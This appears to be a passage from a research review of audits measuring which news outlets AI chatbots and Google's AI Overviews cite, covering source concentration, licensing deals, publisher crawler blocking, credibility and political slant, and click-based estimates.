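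That looks like an effect of the contract, since OpenAI could well supply licensed articles to its own website and not to developers. But part of the gap arose because the web version cited well-known outlets of all kinds more often. Public broadcasters' share was 34.6% there and 12.2% in the API, a nearly threefold difference, while the share of Axel Springer's titles was more than six times as high in the web version. Licensing could explain why Axel Springer's ratio was larger, but so could a search index that happens to favor Welt.de. Even with the extra links to two conservative titles, the average political position of the outlets that ChatGPT cited was close to that of the German public.

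In November 2024, a Poynter writer asked ChatGPT about local politics in Florida. Most of the links went to outlets whose owners had deals with OpenAI, such as the New York Post and People, and few went to the state's big newspapers. But two of the missing papers were suing OpenAI at the time, which gave them a strong reason to block its crawlers. A paper that blocks crawlers can lose links even if OpenAI gives its licensing partners no advantage.

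### Concentrated compared with what

Nielsen found that the four AI tools IPPR tested were more concentrated in their sources than any British route to news was in 2017. This matters most for search, because people who reached news through search, social media or news aggregators that year spread their attention more widely than those who went directly to news sites, who had the most concentrated news diets. If the comparison holds despite its mismatched data, AI tools undo the variety that search engines once added. Nielsen also cites work on France by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, who used a somewhat different method and found HHIs around his threshold of 2,000.

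A rough calculation from IPPR's averages gives a lower figure for Britain. The leading outlet had 34% of a tool's news links, and the second had about a quarter of that (8.5%). No other outlet can have had more than the second, so the HHI over all news links must be between about 1,230 and 1,720, the same concentration as six to eight equally cited outlets.

British news habits today are also very concentrated. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, matched 9,761 news sites around the world to their owners and estimated each site's visits. The BBC had 40% of the British traffic in their data, which by itself adds 1,600 to the HHI. AI Overviews, where the BBC received 41% of news links, look about as concentrated as British web traffic, and ChatGPT, where the Guardian received 27%, may be less concentrated. This comparison is also loose, because visits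 and links are different things, but it makes Nielsen's result look less alarming for the UK.

Carragher and Carley, however, found that AI systems do concentrate attention across many countries. They used counts from the marketing-data company Ahrefs, which records the sites that five AI systems cite when answering questions from Google's "People also ask" boxes. For each country, they divided the HHI of the citations by the HHI of web traffic to the same outlets. The median ratio across 76 countries was 2.08 for Gemini, 1.60 for Microsoft's Copilot, 1.57 for AI Overviews, 1.35 for ChatGPT and 1.23 for Grok. For every system, citations were more concentrated than traffic in at least two thirds of the countries. When they grouped outlets by owner, the ratios fell to between 1.11 and 1.79.

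The ratios are probably somewhat too high. Small samples inflate the HHI, and a small country may receive few citations in the Ahrefs data, whereas estimates of its web traffic cover millions of visits. An AI system also cites only a handful of pages per answer, so Carragher and Carley accept that some extra concentration may be unavoidable. Ahrefs's questions are in English and weighted towards the United States, so they are a poor guide to what a Turkish or Brazilian reader would see. The finding that citations are more concentrated than traffic still seems fairly secure, since a smaller dataset of real users' questions, about 40% of them not in English, showed the same pattern.

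Carragher and Carley also estimate what would happen if all of Google's US search traffic passed through AI Overviews and readers' attention followed the citations. Concentration by owner would rise by 33.3%, compared with 9.9% from the merger that put CBS News and CNN under one company in October 2026. The assumption about attention is a strong one, because they quote an estimate that people click only about one AI citation in twenty.

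### Five models and one election

Before the US midterm elections, Miyazaki and Thompson ran a much larger audit than IPPR's. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, they asked five models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race each day. The question was open enough that answers could focus on how to vote, the candidates' policies or the polls.

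The models differed in what they searched for and which sources they cited. GPT and Gemini searched mostly for candidates' positions and hardly ever for polls, while Claude did the reverse. Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations went to news outlets, and it also used Wikipedia and polls.

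The news outlet cited most often was the Associated Press (AP) for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, the public broadcaster PBS for Gemini, and the New York Times for Grok. The Times has a paywall, which evidently does not rule an outlet out. Yahoo is the hardest to interpret because much of its news consists of other outlets' stories. If many of the Yahoo pages carried AP reports, Claude and GPT were relying on the same journalists more than a count of websites suggests. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on election results, more often than any site that averages polls.

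When two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs had less than 10% of their sources in common. Miyazaki and Thompson conclude that there was "no single AI view of an election". However, the low overlap is weak evidence for this without data on how much a model's sources change when someone repeats the question. If two chatbots each cited five pages at random from the same 50 good ones, they would have an average of 0.5 pages in common, or 10% of each list. Each chatbot would overlap just as little with its own previous answer. The differences in favorite outlets and kinds of source are much harder to attribute to chance, because they persist over thousands of answers.

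### Different favorites, similar habits

In all three countries, the products had favorites but did not agree on them:

| Product | UK, Oct–Nov 2025 | Germany | US Senate races, Oct–Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or GPT | Guardian | Welt.de | AP |
| Gemini | Guardian | Deutschlandfunk | PBS |
| Perplexity | BBC | Tagesschau | – |
| AI Overviews | BBC | Tagesschau | – |
| Claude | – | ZDFheute | Yahoo |
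| Grok | – | – | New York Times |

(A dash means there is no result to report.) The three outlets that OpenAI's chatbot cited most have all had licensing deals with the company, including AP, which signed one in 2023. That fits the explanation that licensing deals lead to more citations, but AP also counts votes and calls races in American elections, so it is an obvious source for a question about the Senate.

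Because chatbots favor different outlets, the public as a whole may see a wider range of outlets than any one user does. If British readers divided their questions equally among IPPR's four tools, the BBC would receive 18% of the news links on average, compared with 31% and 41% in the two tools that cite it. The Guardian would receive at least 16%. Someone who uses only Gemini doesn't get that variety, and the public wouldn't get much of it if most people used the same chatbot.

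Products also differ in how many outlets they cite. In Agora's German data, AI Overviews cited the most sites, 258, but they also gave the most links, which usually means more sites. Claude and Perplexity make a fairer comparison because they gave almost the same number of links. Claude's 900 links went to 209 sites, while Perplexity's 930 went to 117.

However, different AI systems favor similar outlets. Carragher and Carley ranked the outlets in each country by how often each system cited them. The median correlation between two systems was 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings matched web traffic less closely, with a correlation of 0.51 for an individual system, and the most cited outlet was the country's most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. If popularity were the only thing two systems had in common, their rankings should correlate at only about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51).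 The systems may also rely on similar search rankings or have trouble with the same paywalls and blocks.

This is consistent with the Senate study. Two chatbots that both cite the big news agencies often and obscure blogs rarely will have similar outlet rankings over thousands of questions. They can still differ in which outlet they cite most and which links they give in any one answer. A reader who checks a second chatbot will probably see new pages, but many will come from the same kind of well-known, easily accessible outlets.

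### What depends on the questions and the interface

The questions researchers write partly determine which kinds of source chatbots cite. Agora asked for the day's latest developments on a topic, with links, and news outlets supplied 77% of ChatGPT's citations and 73% of Perplexity's. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) put 1,176 prompts about current events to the same two chatbots in German and French, and found shares of 73.2% and 66.5%. With IPPR's broader mix of questions, the share fell to 40% across four tools. In Yang's records of what people actually asked AI search systems in 2025, it was 9%. An audit of news questions can show which outlets a chatbot cites when someone wants news, but not how often users see those outlets cited.

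The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. When Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues asked for a broad mix of sources, ChatGPT's web version listed 1.9 times as many sites and the API 1.4 times as many. Some of the added sites were hyper-partisan, and a few did not exist. A language model wrote IPPR's questions, so they may not be phrased as a British newspaper reader would phrase them.

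A larger study reduces random error but not the effect of these choices. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an audit of 151,872 answers about the US midterms from seven AI products, with 1,571,181 citations. That is about ten times as many answers as in the Senate study. With that many answers, a difference of one percentage point between two products is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still disappear if voters asked about other topics or worded their questions differently.

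Researchers who need thousands of answers often collect them through an API, which is quicker than typing into a website, but the results can be badly misleading about what the public sees. In the Hamburg study, the API drew almost 15% of its citations from encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia, and its sources had a 27.3% overlap with Germany's top media, compared with 45.5% for the web version. An auditor with only the API data would have concluded that ChatGPT barely uses Axel Springer's titles, but one of them was the top source on the public website. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping recommendations, also found that the API and the consumer version of a product cited different sites and different kinds of site.

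These audits also all go out of date quickly. ChatGPT's mix of sources changed from week to week during the five-week Hamburg study, and IPPR warns that the sources "can change overnight". A new contract or block can lead a chatbot to stop citing the outlet it cited most, so the British results describe the autumn of 2025 and may no longer hold.

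## AI search and ordinary search compared on the same queries

If a chatbot cites the Guardian in half of its answers about British news, the chatbot may favor the Guardian, or the Guardian may have the most pages on the subject. Researchers can test this by giving the same query to an AI system and an ordinary search engine. If the Guardian leads in both, the AI system has changed little, but if it leads only in the AI system, the query can't explain the difference. Google's ranking has its own biases, however, so ordinary search isn't a neutral standard.

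The largest comparison of this kind is *The Rise of AI Search*, by Aral, Li and Zuo at MIT. They sent 11,372 English queries to Google and recorded the ordinary results and any AI Overview. They ran the queries in October and November 2024 in the seven countries that then had AI Overviews, repeated them there around the start of September 2025, and added 236 more countries that autumn. The share of US queries with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67% in a year. Since the queries had not changed, the rise must have come from changes Google made.

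However, these queries are a poor sample of news searches. Nearly nine in ten came from three public collections of questions that people had put to Google, Bing and Quora, and the rest included shopping, coding and Covid searches. The team sorted the queries into seven topics, none of which was news or politics. The findings describe AI Overviews in general and may not hold for searches about recent news.

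### How much the sources overlap

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three Google products on 7 and 8 December 2025: ordinary results, AI Overviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. The 11,500 queries mixed everyday searches with product questions, debate questions and "near me" searches. For the 7,439 queries where all three products gave sources, the average Jaccard similarity between the lists of pages was 0.18 for AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. Each product listed about nine pages per query, so 0.18 means roughly three pages in common and 0.11 means roughly two. The two AI products overlapped least, which is odd because AI Overviews run on a version of Gemini.

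Chance explains only part of the difference between products. When the team ran 100 queries twice at the same moment, the similarity between the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini, all far above the similarity between products. AI Overviews are much less stable over longer periods. For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries in July and August 2025 and again in September. The two sets of links had a similarity of 0.45 for ordinary search and 0.18 for AI Overviews. An AI Overview's sources may therefore change about as much in two months as they differ from the ordinary results on a single day.

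Ordinary Google and Bing results also overlap little. Grossman and colleagues compared the two using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of each list. They scored 0.14, compared with 0.23 for ordinary Google results and AI Overviews and 0.21 for ordinary Google results and Gemini. By this measure, switching from Google to Bing changes a reader's sources more than reading the AI Overview does. The researchers argue that publishers have had less reason to care about this difference because few people use Bing.

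The products look more alike when researchers count whole sites instead of pages. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries through four systems: ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. They then compared the 100 sites each system cited most. AI Overviews and ordinary Google results had about 81 of these sites in common (a similarity of 0.68), while GPT-4o-mini with search and ordinary Google had about 40 (0.25). AI Overviews thus seem to draw on much the same well-known sites as Google's results but often link to different pages, whereas the sites OpenAI's model cites most are largely different.

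### Variety within an answer

*The Rise of AI Search* also reports that AI Overviews varied less in content than ordinary results on every topic. To measure this, the team turned each sentence of an Overview, and each extract on the results page, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding). The variety score is the average distance between all pairs:

Variety = average of [1 − cos(a, b)]

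Here *a* and *b* are the embeddings of two sentences or two extracts, and the cosine is close to 1 when their meanings are similar. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI Overviews because sentences in one answer normally stick to one subject, while the extracts come from about ten unconnected websites. An Overview that set out every side of a dispute could still score lower than a page of loosely related links.

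Kirsten and colleagues had a language model list the concepts that each system mentioned in response to a query. Ordinary search results covered 78% of the concepts on average, and the five AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The AI systems covered almost as much as ordinary search on clear questions but fell further behind when a query could mean several things. On the queries where the systems agreed least, ordinary search covered a median of 67% of the concepts, compared with 55% for AI Overviews.

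### Where news outlets gain and lose

In *Answer Bubbles*, news sites made up 7.2% of the citations from GPT-4o-mini with search, compared with 2.4% for AI Overviews and 1.7% for ordinary Google results. GPT-4o-mini cited Reuters for 5% of queries and the Associated Press for 4%, mostly in answers about sports, politics and news. Social media and forums made up only 0.1% of its citations, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for ordinary results.

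This is limited evidence of good news for journalism, because people typed the queries into Google around 2018 and only one of the study's 11 topics was politics and news. The researchers also accessed GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's API, and the Hamburg audit of ChatGPT found that the API and the public website cite quite different outlets.

A citation also doesn't show how much of an answer came from the cited page. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into single factual statements and used another model to estimate how strongly each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, support from social media and forum pages was 22.1 percentage points below the average for the sources in the same answer. Pages under 200 words were 17.7 points below it, and Wikipedia was 5.4 points above. So a newspaper's very short item may get a link while a longer page supplies most of the answer.

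Blocking has a much clearer effect. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN, the *New York Times*, Reuters, NPR and NBC News, although ordinary search and AI Overviews had each used them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, the name in robots.txt that controls whether Gemini may use a site. The BBC's absence from Gemini in IPPR's British audit was therefore not peculiar to the 100 questions used there.

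AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block Google-Extended, even after the researchers adjusted for popularity and type of content. This is harder to explain, because Google says the block does not affect AI Overviews. Sites that block Google-Extended may share another trait that the adjustment missed, such as paywalls.

Political queries gave a different result. The team asked "What is the politician [name] known for?" about every member of the US Congress and every runner-up in the last election. AI Overviews cited the *New York Times*, Politico and the Associated Press more often than ordinary search did, and congress.gov less often. Gemini relied more on Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans, and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. On the general queries, AI Overviews had cited the *New York Times* less often than ordinary search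 did. A study of general queries can therefore be wrong about whether AI search cites a particular newspaper more or less often on political ones.

### Credibility and political lean

*The Rise of AI Search* found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility and left-leaning sources than ordinary search results did, and more low-credibility, right-leaning and centrist ones. The ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which had rated only 20.8% of the sites in ordinary results and 18.7% of those in AI Overviews. The "low credibility" group includes sites that MBFC rates as medium. The "center" group includes sites that it labels pro-science, so extra links to medical sites would appear as a shift toward the political center. With 2.8 million pages of results, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Studies that use clicks or real conversations do not all find the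 same lean.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that sources in AI Overviews were more credible on average than links elsewhere on the same results pages. The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending US queries from 13 March to 21 April 2026, and Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. They scored each source's credibility from 0 to 1 using ratings that Lin and colleagues had combined from several lists. Sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.645 for the other links. For political queries, the averages were 0.737 and 0.670.

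Xu and colleagues suggest that MBFC's broad categories may have misled the MIT team. But their own baseline had 308,407 links from 7,583 results pages, or about 41 per page, far more than the ten or so ordinary results that the other studies used. Social media and video platforms supplied 41.4% of those links but only 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews. Facebook scores 0.407 on their scale and Reuters 1.000, so much of the gap may come from AI Overviews citing fewer social media posts, and it doesn't show that they choose better newspapers.

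The results for American politicians fall between these two. MBFC had rated about half of the sources, a much larger share than for general searches. The share of sources with medium or low credibility was 10.6% in ordinary results, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. For political searches, the sources in AI Overviews look about as credible as those in ordinary results, and Gemini's look somewhat less credible.

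### Popular sites or little-visited ones

The studies also seem to contradict each other on whether AI search favors large sites. *The Rise of AI Search* reports that AI Overviews linked more to the 1,000 most visited sites and less to all the others, and warns of a web where only top publishers get traffic. Grossman and colleagues report that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to cite popular sites. The published percentages for AI Overviews are closer than these summaries suggest:

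| Study | What it counts | Ordinary results | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise of AI Search* | Sites outside the top million | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Sites outside the top million | 11% | 15% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Sites in the top 1,000 | 38% | 34% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Sources in the top 1,000 | 37.8% | 36.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | First-listed source in the top 1,000 | 52.7% | 40.0% |

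In every row, the sites in AI Overviews are slightly less popular than those in ordinary search results. This includes the row from *The Rise of AI Search*, whose appendix seems somewhat inconsistent with its main finding.

The MIT team's averaging method could explain the mismatch. For its main finding, the team calculated the share of popular sites for each query in each country and averaged those shares, using only searches that returned an AI Overview. The appendix figures appear to pool the sites from all searches. Suppose one AI Overview has two links, both to popular sites, and another has 18 links, nine of them to obscure sites. The average share of obscure sites is 25%, but the pooled share is 45%. The number of links does vary this much in practice, as Kirsten and colleagues found that 15% of AI Overviews had at most two links and about 2% had more than 30.

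Differences in the queries probably explain little, because all three studies used mostly general searches and the MIT team took many of its queries from the same public collections as the other two. The countries may matter more, because the MIT averages give a query from Fiji the same weight as one from the United States, while the other two studies report mainly American results. Kirsten and colleagues found only minor differences between the US and Germany, but that is weak evidence about the other 200 or so countries.

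The popularity lists also differ. The MIT team used Cisco Umbrella, which ranks sites by how often devices look up their addresses, including lookups by background apps. The others used Tranco, which combines several rankings. This could affect which sites count as the top 1,000, but it can't explain the whole dispute, since both lists place more of the AI Overviews' sites outside the top million.

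The popularity of cited sites varies considerably between AI products. Gemini took 27.9% of its sources from the top 1,000 sites, almost ten percentage points less than ordinary search. Blocking must account for some of that gap, because Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Yelp block Google-Extended, as do the 21 publishers. In September 2025, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that Kirsten and colleagues tested cited more popular sites than ordinary Google did on questions about President Trump's executive orders. For political news, the warning about large sites may therefore fit OpenAI's models better than Google's.

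AI Overviews probably cite slightly less popular sites than ordinary search does, at least in the US. The difference is small across all links but much larger for the source listed first, which matters because Google shows only three of an Overview's sources until the reader asks for more.

Small newspapers don't necessarily benefit when popular sites lose links in AI search. AI Overviews and Gemini most strongly avoided sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in popularity, a range that probably includes many large regional papers. The popularity figures also cover shops, encyclopedias and video platforms, so the lost links may go to sites that don't publish news.

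AI Overviews also had lower source concentration, which is a separate measure from popularity. In the study of trending searches, the five most cited sites received 20.0% of the links in AI Overviews and 39.1% of those on the results pages, though the long list of social media links inflates the second figure. *USA Today* was the only news outlet among the AI Overviews' top five, with 2.8% of the links. Carragher and Carley could still be right that AI citations are more concentrated than web traffic, because they looked only at news outlets and compared citations with visits.

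### When Google shows an AI Overview for news

All these comparisons of AI Overviews depend on Google showing one, and for political and news searches that varies enormously:

| Searches | Place and date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Political issues, elections, politicians and political news | Australia, April–June 2025 | Nearly half |
| Named US politicians | US, December 2025 | 93.8% |
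| Trending topics of all kinds | US, December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Trending political topics | US, March–April 2026 | 7.5% |

The Australian figure comes from Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, who examined more than 17,000 results pages on desktop and mobile devices. According to ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026), searches about political issues produced long, structured summaries, often without prominent links in the text, while searches about political news and procedure produced shorter ones. Google sometimes displayed a message, without giving a reason, that no Overview was available, most often for political figures and sensitive topics.

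The American figures suggest that a query's timing and wording affect whether Google shows an AI Overview as much as its subject does. In December 2025, AI Overviews appeared for 4.8% of queries that had begun trending in the past five days and 12.7% of older ones. In the spring of 2026, they appeared for 64.7% of trending queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other trending queries. A search for "senate vote" will probably return a list of links, while "why did the senate vote fail" is much more likely to bring up an AI-written answer. Comparisons of sources in AI Overviews are therefore more informative about background questions than about breaking news.

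Waiting for more reporting is sensible. For example, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview declared Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

Google has kept changing what it shows around elections. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that from about 2 February 2026, Google's AI answers began to appear as bare lists of links, especially for election queries. Before the German state elections in September, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch tested when AI results appeared and found the pattern hard to explain (Reuter 2026, *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*). On the day of the US midterms in November, Google showed live results and news stories in place of AI Overviews (Goodwin 2026, *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day*).

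A larger change came in May 2026, when Google announced that some searches would open an interactive AI page instead of the usual list of links, according to Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to Search* (2026). The Washington University team had finished collecting its data a month earlier, and the Australian and MIT data are older still. In searches that now open the AI page, readers no longer first see the ordinary results that these studies used as a baseline.

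## What users' conversations and clicks show

With data from real use, researchers don't choose the questions in advance, as they do when they write 100 of their own or reuse thousands of old Google searches. Some of this data comes from websites where people ask AI systems whatever they like, and some consists of estimates of which sites people visit from a chatbot. Neither kind represents the general public. The conversations show which sites a chatbot links to, but not which ones people visit, and a chatbot that links to many sites may still send most of its visitors to a few.

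### Links in the Search Arena conversations

Yang studied conversations from a website described in *Search Arena* (2025), which opened on March 18, 2025, as a tab on Chatbot Arena. Visitors typed a question, read answers from two AI models and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks, the website collected 24,069 conversations with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Perplexity's Sonar. The answers contained 366,087 links to 83,533 sites. Of those sites, 1,795 were news outlets, which received 9% of the links.

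| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per answer | 1.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| News links per 100 answers | 34 | 37 | 72 |
| News as a share of all links | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| Top news outlet and its share of news links | Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Top 20 outlets' share of news links | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Left-leaning share of news links | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
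| Right-leaning share of news links | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality share of news links | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

By Yang's totals for each model, news made up a larger share of links from OpenAI's models than from other companies' models. But OpenAI's models gave fewer than two links per answer and Perplexity's gave more than nine, so Perplexity's users saw about twice as many news links per answer.

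OpenAI's models had by far the most concentrated news sources. Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) together received 35% of the models' news links, and the *Financial Times* came third with 7%. The published top-20 shares imply an HHI of about 800, equivalent to roughly 12 equally cited outlets. The same calculation gives at least 80 outlets for Google's models and more than 90 for Perplexity's. The AP and the *Financial Times* both had licensing deals with OpenAI, which may have increased their share of links.

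All three companies' models cited far more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. OpenAI's models had the smallest left-leaning share but the most lopsided ratio of left to right, at about 48 to one. Much of this tilt comes from foreign sites, whose political leaning is poorly measured by scores based on American audiences. In OpenAI's top 20, foreign outlets such as *El País* and *Le Monde* account for about two thirds of the left-leaning links. In Google's and Perplexity's, they account for about four fifths and include Al Jazeera, *The Hindu* and China's Sina. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet memes, also counts as a left-leaning news outlet.

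The tilt remains for American users. Yang ran a regression on 9,098 answers to English questions, adjusting for the subject and wording of the question, the user's country and the model. For the baseline case, an American using a Perplexity model, it estimated that 18.5% of news links were left-leaning and 2.5% were right-leaning. These figures are partly artificial because the baseline sets the number of links and other quantities to zero, but they still suggest that foreign sites account for only part of the tilt.

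The chatbots rarely linked to low-quality news sites. The ratings cover 81% of the news links, and fewer than one in nine rated links went to a site below Yang's cut-off. More than half of the low-quality links from Google's models went to indiatimes.com, the domain of the *Times of India*, so Google's figure doesn't mainly reflect invented stories on obscure websites.

### What users voted for

Users' votes make it possible to test whether people prefer answers with certain kinds of sources. Yang used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn head-to-head contests into scores. It gives the probability that a user prefers answer A to answer B as:

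P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

Each answer's score *q* is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length, its number of links and the left-leaning share of its news links. Fitting the model gives the weights that best predict the votes. If users liked left-leaning sources, the left-leaning share would get a positive weight.

Neither the slant nor the quality of the news sources was a statistically significant predictor of which answer users voted for. Longer answers won more often, and little else predicted the votes. The test used 1,534 votes, after Yang removed ties and pairs in which either answer had no news links. Right-leaning and low-quality links were so rare that the test could have detected only a strong preference about them. The votes also don't show whether people looked at the sources and didn't mind them, or never looked.

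Arena visitors are an unusual group. They were testing AI models for free, and the questions that Yang sorted by topic include clusters about AI software, stock prices and which of two fictional characters would win a fight. The prompts came in more than 70 languages, and only 58.3% were in English. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyzes several public collections of chatbot conversations, warns that none is a random sample of AI use. Companies have since replaced all the models in Yang's data, which date from spring 2025.

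Another collection, *ShareChat* (2025), includes Grok, which was not in the arena data. In conversations that Grok users had shared, the chatbot cited X most often, 40,624 times. X has the same owner as xAI, the company that makes Grok. Wikipedia came second with 12,507 citations, followed by large outlets including the BBC, the *Guardian*, Yahoo and the *New York Times*. Perplexity's most cited sites were Wikipedia, Reddit and the US National Institutes of Health. People share conversations they find useful, funny or shocking, so these counts may not match everyday use either.

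### Where chatbot users click

Zhou and colleagues studied clicks instead of links. They used Semrush's monthly estimates for 8,082 sites with MBFC ratings to compare visits from five chatbots with visits from ordinary search. These are the results for 2025:

| Route to the site | HHI | Effective number of outlets | Factual index (lower is better) | Slant index (negative is left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
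| Ordinary search | 57 | 175 | 2.50 | −0.43 |
| Grok | 166 | 60 | 2.18 | −0.47 |
| ChatGPT | 166–475 | 21–60 | 1.68–2.18 | −0.48 |
| Gemini | 166–475 | 21–60 | 1.68–2.18 | −0.42 |
| Claude | 166–475 | 21–60 | 1.68–2.18 | −0.72 |
| Perplexity | 475 | 21 | 1.68 | −0.41 |

(For ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the first three columns give the range between Grok and Perplexity.) Visits from every chatbot were more concentrated than visits from search. Perplexity's HHI is more than 400 points above that of search, a gap too large to be explained by sample size. Chatbots send far fewer visitors than Google, and small samples inflate the HHI, but chance would add only about 50 points even if the estimates rested on just 200 independent clicks.

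In the arena data, Perplexity's news links were spread over the equivalent of more than 90 outlets, but in Semrush's data its visitors went to the equivalent of 21 sites. Some of this gap may arise because the two studies count different sites, and because the arena tested models that Perplexity sells to developers, not its public website. Readers may also click the familiar name in a list of nine links, in which case the traffic publishers receive would be much more concentrated than the links readers see.

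The chatbots' better factual scores partly reflect the kinds of sites in the sample, which includes academic journals, charities and foundations as well as news outlets. Journals received 10% to 16% of visits from chatbots and 1.7% of those from search. Newspapers received 6% to 13% from chatbots and 23.6% from search. A chatbot that moved an eighth of its visits from sites that score 2.5 to journals that score 0.5 would improve its factual index by 0.25 points without sending anyone to a better newspaper. That improvement is most of the gap between Grok and ordinary search.

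Claude is the only chatbot that sends people to sites clearly further left, on average, than search does. The gap is 0.29 points on a 20-point scale, about what would result if four in every 100 visits went to a site rated −7 instead of one rated zero. Claude's users may also lean further left than Google's or ask about different subjects, and Semrush's figures can't separate the chatbot's choices from theirs.

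Although the averages are similar, sites that MBFC rates near the center received 53% to 66% of visits from chatbots and 31.2% of visits from ordinary search. Search sent a larger share of its visitors to partisan sites on both sides, and those visits largely canceled out in the average. Journals probably account for part of the chatbots' centrist share.

All of these figures are commercial estimates, and Semrush has no data for ChatGPT from October 2023 through April 2024. Most people read an answer without opening a link, so click data leave them out. Yang cites work by Robertson and colleagues showing that Google users engage with more partisan news than the search engine shows them, so a slant in clicks may come from readers.

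### Which publishers block crawlers

Publishers blocked crawlers at different times, so researchers can treat the blocking as a natural experiment and compare sites that had blocked with those that had not. Zhou and colleagues used web archives to reconstruct each site's robots.txt file month by month. They counted a site as blocking a chatbot only if it barred a crawler that the chatbot uses to find or open pages, not one that only collects training data. By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites had blocked ChatGPT at some point and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 had blocked Grok. Gemini had the highest count, 2,871, almost entirely because of Google-Extended, which also controls whether a site's content can be used for training.

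Depending on the chatbot, between 85% and 97% of the sites that block it have high factual ratings from MBFC, compared with 54.5% of all sites in the sample. Newspapers make up between 47% and 96% of blockers but only 26% of the sample. Most blockers are rated centrist or center-left, and few are small.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found an even sharper divide between reputable news sites and sites that MBFC rates as spreading misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023. Larger publishers may have more staff to maintain such rules, so the gap doesn't show that misinformation publishers want AI companies to crawl their sites.

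To see how blocking affects the supply of sources, Zhou and colleagues recalculated the three scores each month for the sites that had not yet blocked a given chatbot. They gave each site a fixed weight based on its 2022 search traffic, so the scores changed only when sites blocked the chatbot. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, the remaining sites became less factual and further to the right on average. Gemini's remaining sites became more concentrated, but their quality and slant hardly changed. So few sites had blocked Claude or Grok that their scores changed little on any measure.

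This calculation overstates the change because it treats sites that block a chatbot as completely gone. These sites still receive visits from Perplexity, and the experiment shows roughly how many.

### How much blocking reduces referrals

A newspaper's visits from Perplexity before and after a block are a poor guide to the block's effect, because Perplexity was growing. A difference-in-differences comparison uses other sites to estimate what would have happened without the block. Suppose a newspaper gets 100 visits a month from Perplexity before blocking it and 80 afterwards, a fall of 20%. Over the same period, similar sites that didn't block went from 100 visits to 150. The newspaper would probably have reached 150 too, so the block cost it 70 of 150 visits, or 47%. Researchers usually do this in logarithms, so that equal percentage changes count equally at large and small sites:

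(ln 80 − ln 100) − (ln 150 − ln 100) ≈ −0.63

Since e^−0.63 is about 0.53, the newspaper kept 53% of the visits it would otherwise have had.

Zhou and colleagues applied this method to 2,309 sites that blocked Perplexity and 5,427 that never did. Sites blocked it in different months, so a site that had not yet blocked it could serve as a comparison for one that had. Three versions of the calculation gave effects between −0.61 and −0.65, which corresponds to a 46% to 48% fall in visits from Perplexity.

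The method assumes that visits to both groups would have grown at the same rate if no publisher had blocked AI crawlers. Nobody can observe that, but visits to the two groups did follow similar trends in the 12 months before a block, which gives the assumption some support. A harder problem is that a newspaper that edits its robots.txt file may also turn on a firewall against AI crawlers or send an AI company a legal letter at the same time, and the estimate would include the effects of those steps.

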